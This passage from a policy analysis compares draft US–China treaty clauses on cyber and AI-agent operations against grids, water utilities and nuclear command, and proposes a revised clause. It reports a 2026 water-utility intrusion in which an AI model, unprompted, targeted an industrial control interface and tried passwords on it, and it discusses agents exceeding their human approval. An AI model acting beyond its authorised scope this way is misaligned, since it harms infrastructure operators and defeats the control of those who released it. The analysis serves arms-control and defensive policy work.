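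Copying office e-mail is ordinary espionage, and the secret flaw gives the agency no access to any grid. Someone could reasonably call both harmful, because the e-mail might contain passwords and the flaw leaves every user of the equipment exposed. The narrow clause would then miss six harmful acts and the middle clause four, while the broad clause would still miss two. The broad clause looks better the more a drafter worries about preparation for an attack.

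The counts also depend on the choice of cases. Adding five more examples of everyday spying would have made the broad clause look much worse, and adding five more of planted access would have made the narrow clause look much worse. The table is therefore more useful for finding faults in the wording than for ranking the clauses.

### Four cases that separate the clauses

**Planted access.** The officer used an AI model to write the code and did everything else by hand. The narrow clause allows this because nothing has stopped working. The middle clause bans it because the officer entered the controls. The broad clause bans it only because the AI model wrote the code, so an officer who wrote the code personally could legally hide in the same controls. To prove a violation of the broad clause, the victim would have to show who or what wrote the code, and it will rarely find that evidence on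 its computers. The middle clause requires proof only of the entry, which the victim could hope to provide.

**Office e-mail.** Both governments would probably break the broad clause within days, since both spy on companies in these sectors and their officers now have AI tools. The middle clause does not prohibit this spying as long as the agent stays in the office network. An intrusion at a Mexican water utility in January 2026 shows why that condition matters. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes it as part of a larger campaign against Mexican government organisations, in which an unknown intruder used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Nobody had explicitly told the AI to look for operational technology, according to WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026). It still identified an interface to the industrial systems as a valuable target,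 recommended trying passwords on it, and tried them without success.

If a government agency had run that operation after approving only the theft of e-mail, it might not have broken the middle clause. The agent never entered the controls, and a human had approved a target and an effect before its release. The clause doesn't require the agent to keep to what the human approved.

**The early-warning link.** Under the narrow clause, the two governments would argue about who disrupted the link. The attacker could say that the victim's own engineers switched it off, and the victim could reply that its engineers had no safe alternative. The attacker would have an even better defence if the clause had copied the *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), which forbids actions "aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" nuclear sites, because the attacker had aimed at something else.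 The middle clause avoids the argument because a violation depends only on whether the agent entered the link.

The broad clause does surprisingly badly here because it may permit this accident even though it bans scanning a substation, which is less serious. Neither country's published list of critical infrastructure sectors names nuclear command, and a lawyer could deny that an operation was "against" a system its planners never meant to touch. Jiang (2026) writes that adding AI to already entangled space, cyber and nuclear systems complicates matters further.

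In one case, a laboratory uses AI to find a flaw in its own copy of a grid controller and reports it to the maker. The narrow and middle clauses clearly allow this because the laboratory doesn't touch anyone else's network. The broad clause forbids "activity against critical infrastructure", and a suspicious government could say that looking for ways to break grid equipment qualifies. Careful researchers might then stop using AI for this work, while criminals would continue. A research exemption could solve the problem, but the narrow and middle clauses don't need one for this case.

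### Revising the middle clause

The middle clause is the best starting point, but it has at least four faults. It says nothing about access that an agency already holds, or about agents that exceed their approval. It also ignores acts that no government ordered. None of the ten cases reveals the fourth fault, which is that an attacker could destroy a power company's office systems and cause a blackout without entering the operational technology. One revision can deal with all four:

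> Neither party shall use computer networks to disrupt the other party's nuclear command, control and communications, or the services listed in the annex. Neither party shall enter, try to enter or remain in those command systems or the operational technology that supplies those services. Neither party shall release an AI agent where it could reach any of these systems unless a named officer has approved its target and effect, and the agent shall enter only systems whose owners the approval names. Neither party shall knowingly support others in any of these acts. A party that learns of such an act from its territory, whoever is behind it, shall inform the other party within 24 hours and do what it can to stop the act.

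| Case | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant agent in grid controls | Unclear | Banned |
| Malware removal from routers abroad | Unclear | Banned, unless the approval names every router's owner |
| Company's test agent in a water plant | Allowed | Still no breach at first, but the government must act and report once it knows |
| Criminal blackout | Allowed | Still no breach at first, but the government must act and report if the attack comes from its territory |
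| Agent tries passwords on a control system and fails | Probably allowed | Banned |
| Attack on office systems that causes a blackout | Allowed | Banned |

The number of unclear cases among the original ten falls from two to none. By a strict count, the clause still misses two harmful acts because a promise between governments cannot bind criminals or companies, although the clause does give the victim someone to contact and something to demand.

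The criminal case may soon deserve more weight than it gets as one of the ten cases. Sabin reports that the security company Frenos tested whether ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems. Three succeeded in roughly 90 percent of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2 percent and the best American one in 5.2 percent. The models only wrote plans, using information the researchers gave them. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot easily check the results. But Frenos used a fairly simple harness, and a better one might have raised the scores. If open-weight models catch up, the attacks that none of the original clauses covers could become the most common.

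### What the revision costs

Governments would give up the most under the words "remain in". On the day the treaty took effect, each would have to abandon whatever access it had to the other's grid controls and nuclear command. Neither could confirm that the other had done so. A government that complied would lose a means of pressure that its rival might keep. Some officials will therefore prefer the original wording, which lets both sides keep their existing access.

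The phrase "try to enter" creates a new boundary dispute, because a nervous defender could call any scan an attempt. The definitions should specify that an attempt begins when someone uses a password or exploits a flaw, not when software only requests a device's identity. They should also cover engineers' laptops that can operate the equipment, and exempt tests the operator has consented to.

The revision also bans one harmless act, an agency cleaning infected routers abroad on its own. Because the agency rarely knows who owns the routers, it would have to send their addresses to the other government and ask for help. That restriction seems acceptable.

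The duty to inform resembles one proposed for South Asia. Dalton (2017), in *Modernize the South Asia Nuclear Facility “Non-Attack” Agreement*, suggested adding large dams to the India–Pakistan pact and requiring each side to tell the other about threats to protected sites "in a timely manner". He expected that intelligence agencies would prefer collecting information to sharing it, especially with an adversary, and that the recipient might dismiss a warning as an attempt to escape blame. Both difficulties would apply equally here.

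A 24-hour deadline may be particularly hard for China to meet. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited by AsiaOne, wrote that Chinese officials do not want to communicate with the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". The first notice should therefore be a fixed form that an official can send without a political decision, and any explanation can follow later.

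The planned US–China incident channel would be the obvious route for such notices. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking" before a crisis. Routine reports of harmless stray agents could help create that habit.

### Comparison with a published draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty on a different subject. It would stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. The drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Each article has a section on precedents and another explaining the drafters' choices, so a negotiator can see which phrases governments have accepted before and which the drafters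 invented.

The same treatment of the revised cyber clause gives an uncomfortable result.

| Wording | Closest precedent | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| "Knowingly support" | US–China cyber agreement, 2015 | It applies to disruption and entry, not commercial theft |
| "Disrupt" nuclear command | US–Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities, 1989 | The two sides' forces need not be near each other, and nobody has to be in danger |
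| "Enter, try to enter or remain in" | None that both governments have accepted | The whole phrase |
| "A named officer has approved" | Lima statement on nuclear decisions, 2024 | It applies to cyber operations and limits what the approval covers |
| "Inform the other party within 24 hours" | Convention on notification of nuclear accidents, 1986 | A fixed deadline, and a duty to report deliberate acts |

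The clauses depend most on the phrase about entry, which has no precedent. Negotiators could borrow most of the other wording, but should expect to spend much of their time on this phrase.

Scher and colleagues can be more exact because their treaty regulates something countable. It would forbid training a model with more than 10^24 computing operations, require approval above 10^22, and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use computation as a proxy. The cyber clause likewise uses entry as a proxy for intent to sabotage.

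The superintelligence draft also leaves some definitions for later, with bracketed notes saying that an annex must supply them. This is workable because the draft creates a technical body that could propose changes. In urgent cases the body's director could change certain limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless a council led by the United States and China approved it. A two-party cyber clause would have no such body, so its definitions must be ready at signature, and both governments would have to agree to any amendment.

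Scher and colleagues allow 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to clarify it. They shortened the ten days in the Chemical Weapons Convention because digital events move quickly. Five days would suit a dispute over whether a past intrusion broke the rules, but it is far too long while an agent is still active in a grid.

Two of their provisions would conflict with the cyber clause. The first authorises "cyber operations to sabotage AI development" as a last resort, and asks states to limit harm to essential services only "wherever practical". A state could therefore claim that one treaty allowed it to black out a data centre through the local grid, even though the other forbade it. The second counts cyber capabilities among the means of checking compliance that states promise not to obstruct. A power company that expelled a foreign intruder might then be accused of interfering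 with verification. Governments that wanted both treaties would have to state which one prevails.

### What to publish and what to keep confidential

Everyone who has to obey the clause must be able to read it, including contractors and AI companies, whose tests governments would have to regulate. The public text should therefore contain the clause, the definitions, the list of protected services, the standard for approving an agent and the reporting deadlines. It can also name the publicly known early-warning satellites and radars.

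A confidential annex should hold the information that only the two governments need, such as the duty officers' contact details, the internet addresses of protected control networks, and the format for sharing a pattern that helps defenders find a stray agent. A company could ask its own government to check a planned test against the addresses, so the company would not need to see them. The address list should cover all companies of a given type so that it does not single out the most important ones.

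Nuclear arms control offers a model for this division. The two sides signed an agreement on exchanging geographic coordinates and site diagrams on the same day as the 1991 START treaty. It was one of several related agreements described in FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Related Agreements*. The public could read the limits and the rules, and the later New START treaty let each government publish data about its own forces. But coordinates and site diagrams, the most useful information for targeting, stayed confidential under New START unless both governments agreed to release them.

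The India–Pakistan lists show the risk of relying too heavily on secrecy. Dalton reports that analysts in both countries consistently say the lists are incomplete. Nobody outside the governments can check, and the agreement has no verification. Stores of nuclear weapons material arguably fit the agreement's definition of a protected site, yet Dalton finds it unimaginable that either country would disclose them. The cyber treaty should make protection depend on the public definitions. A waterworks missing from the confidential annex would then still be off limits, and a government could not claim that a site was unprotected because the other side had forgotten to list it.

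Some information should appear in neither document, including exploits and the rented telephone lines that secretly carry nuclear orders.

The public text also needs an agreed definition of AI in both languages, since the two governments use different terms for it. India and Pakistan settled such problems in advance by making the English version of their agreement decisive. China is unlikely to accept that, so American and Chinese translators would have to compare every defined term before signing.
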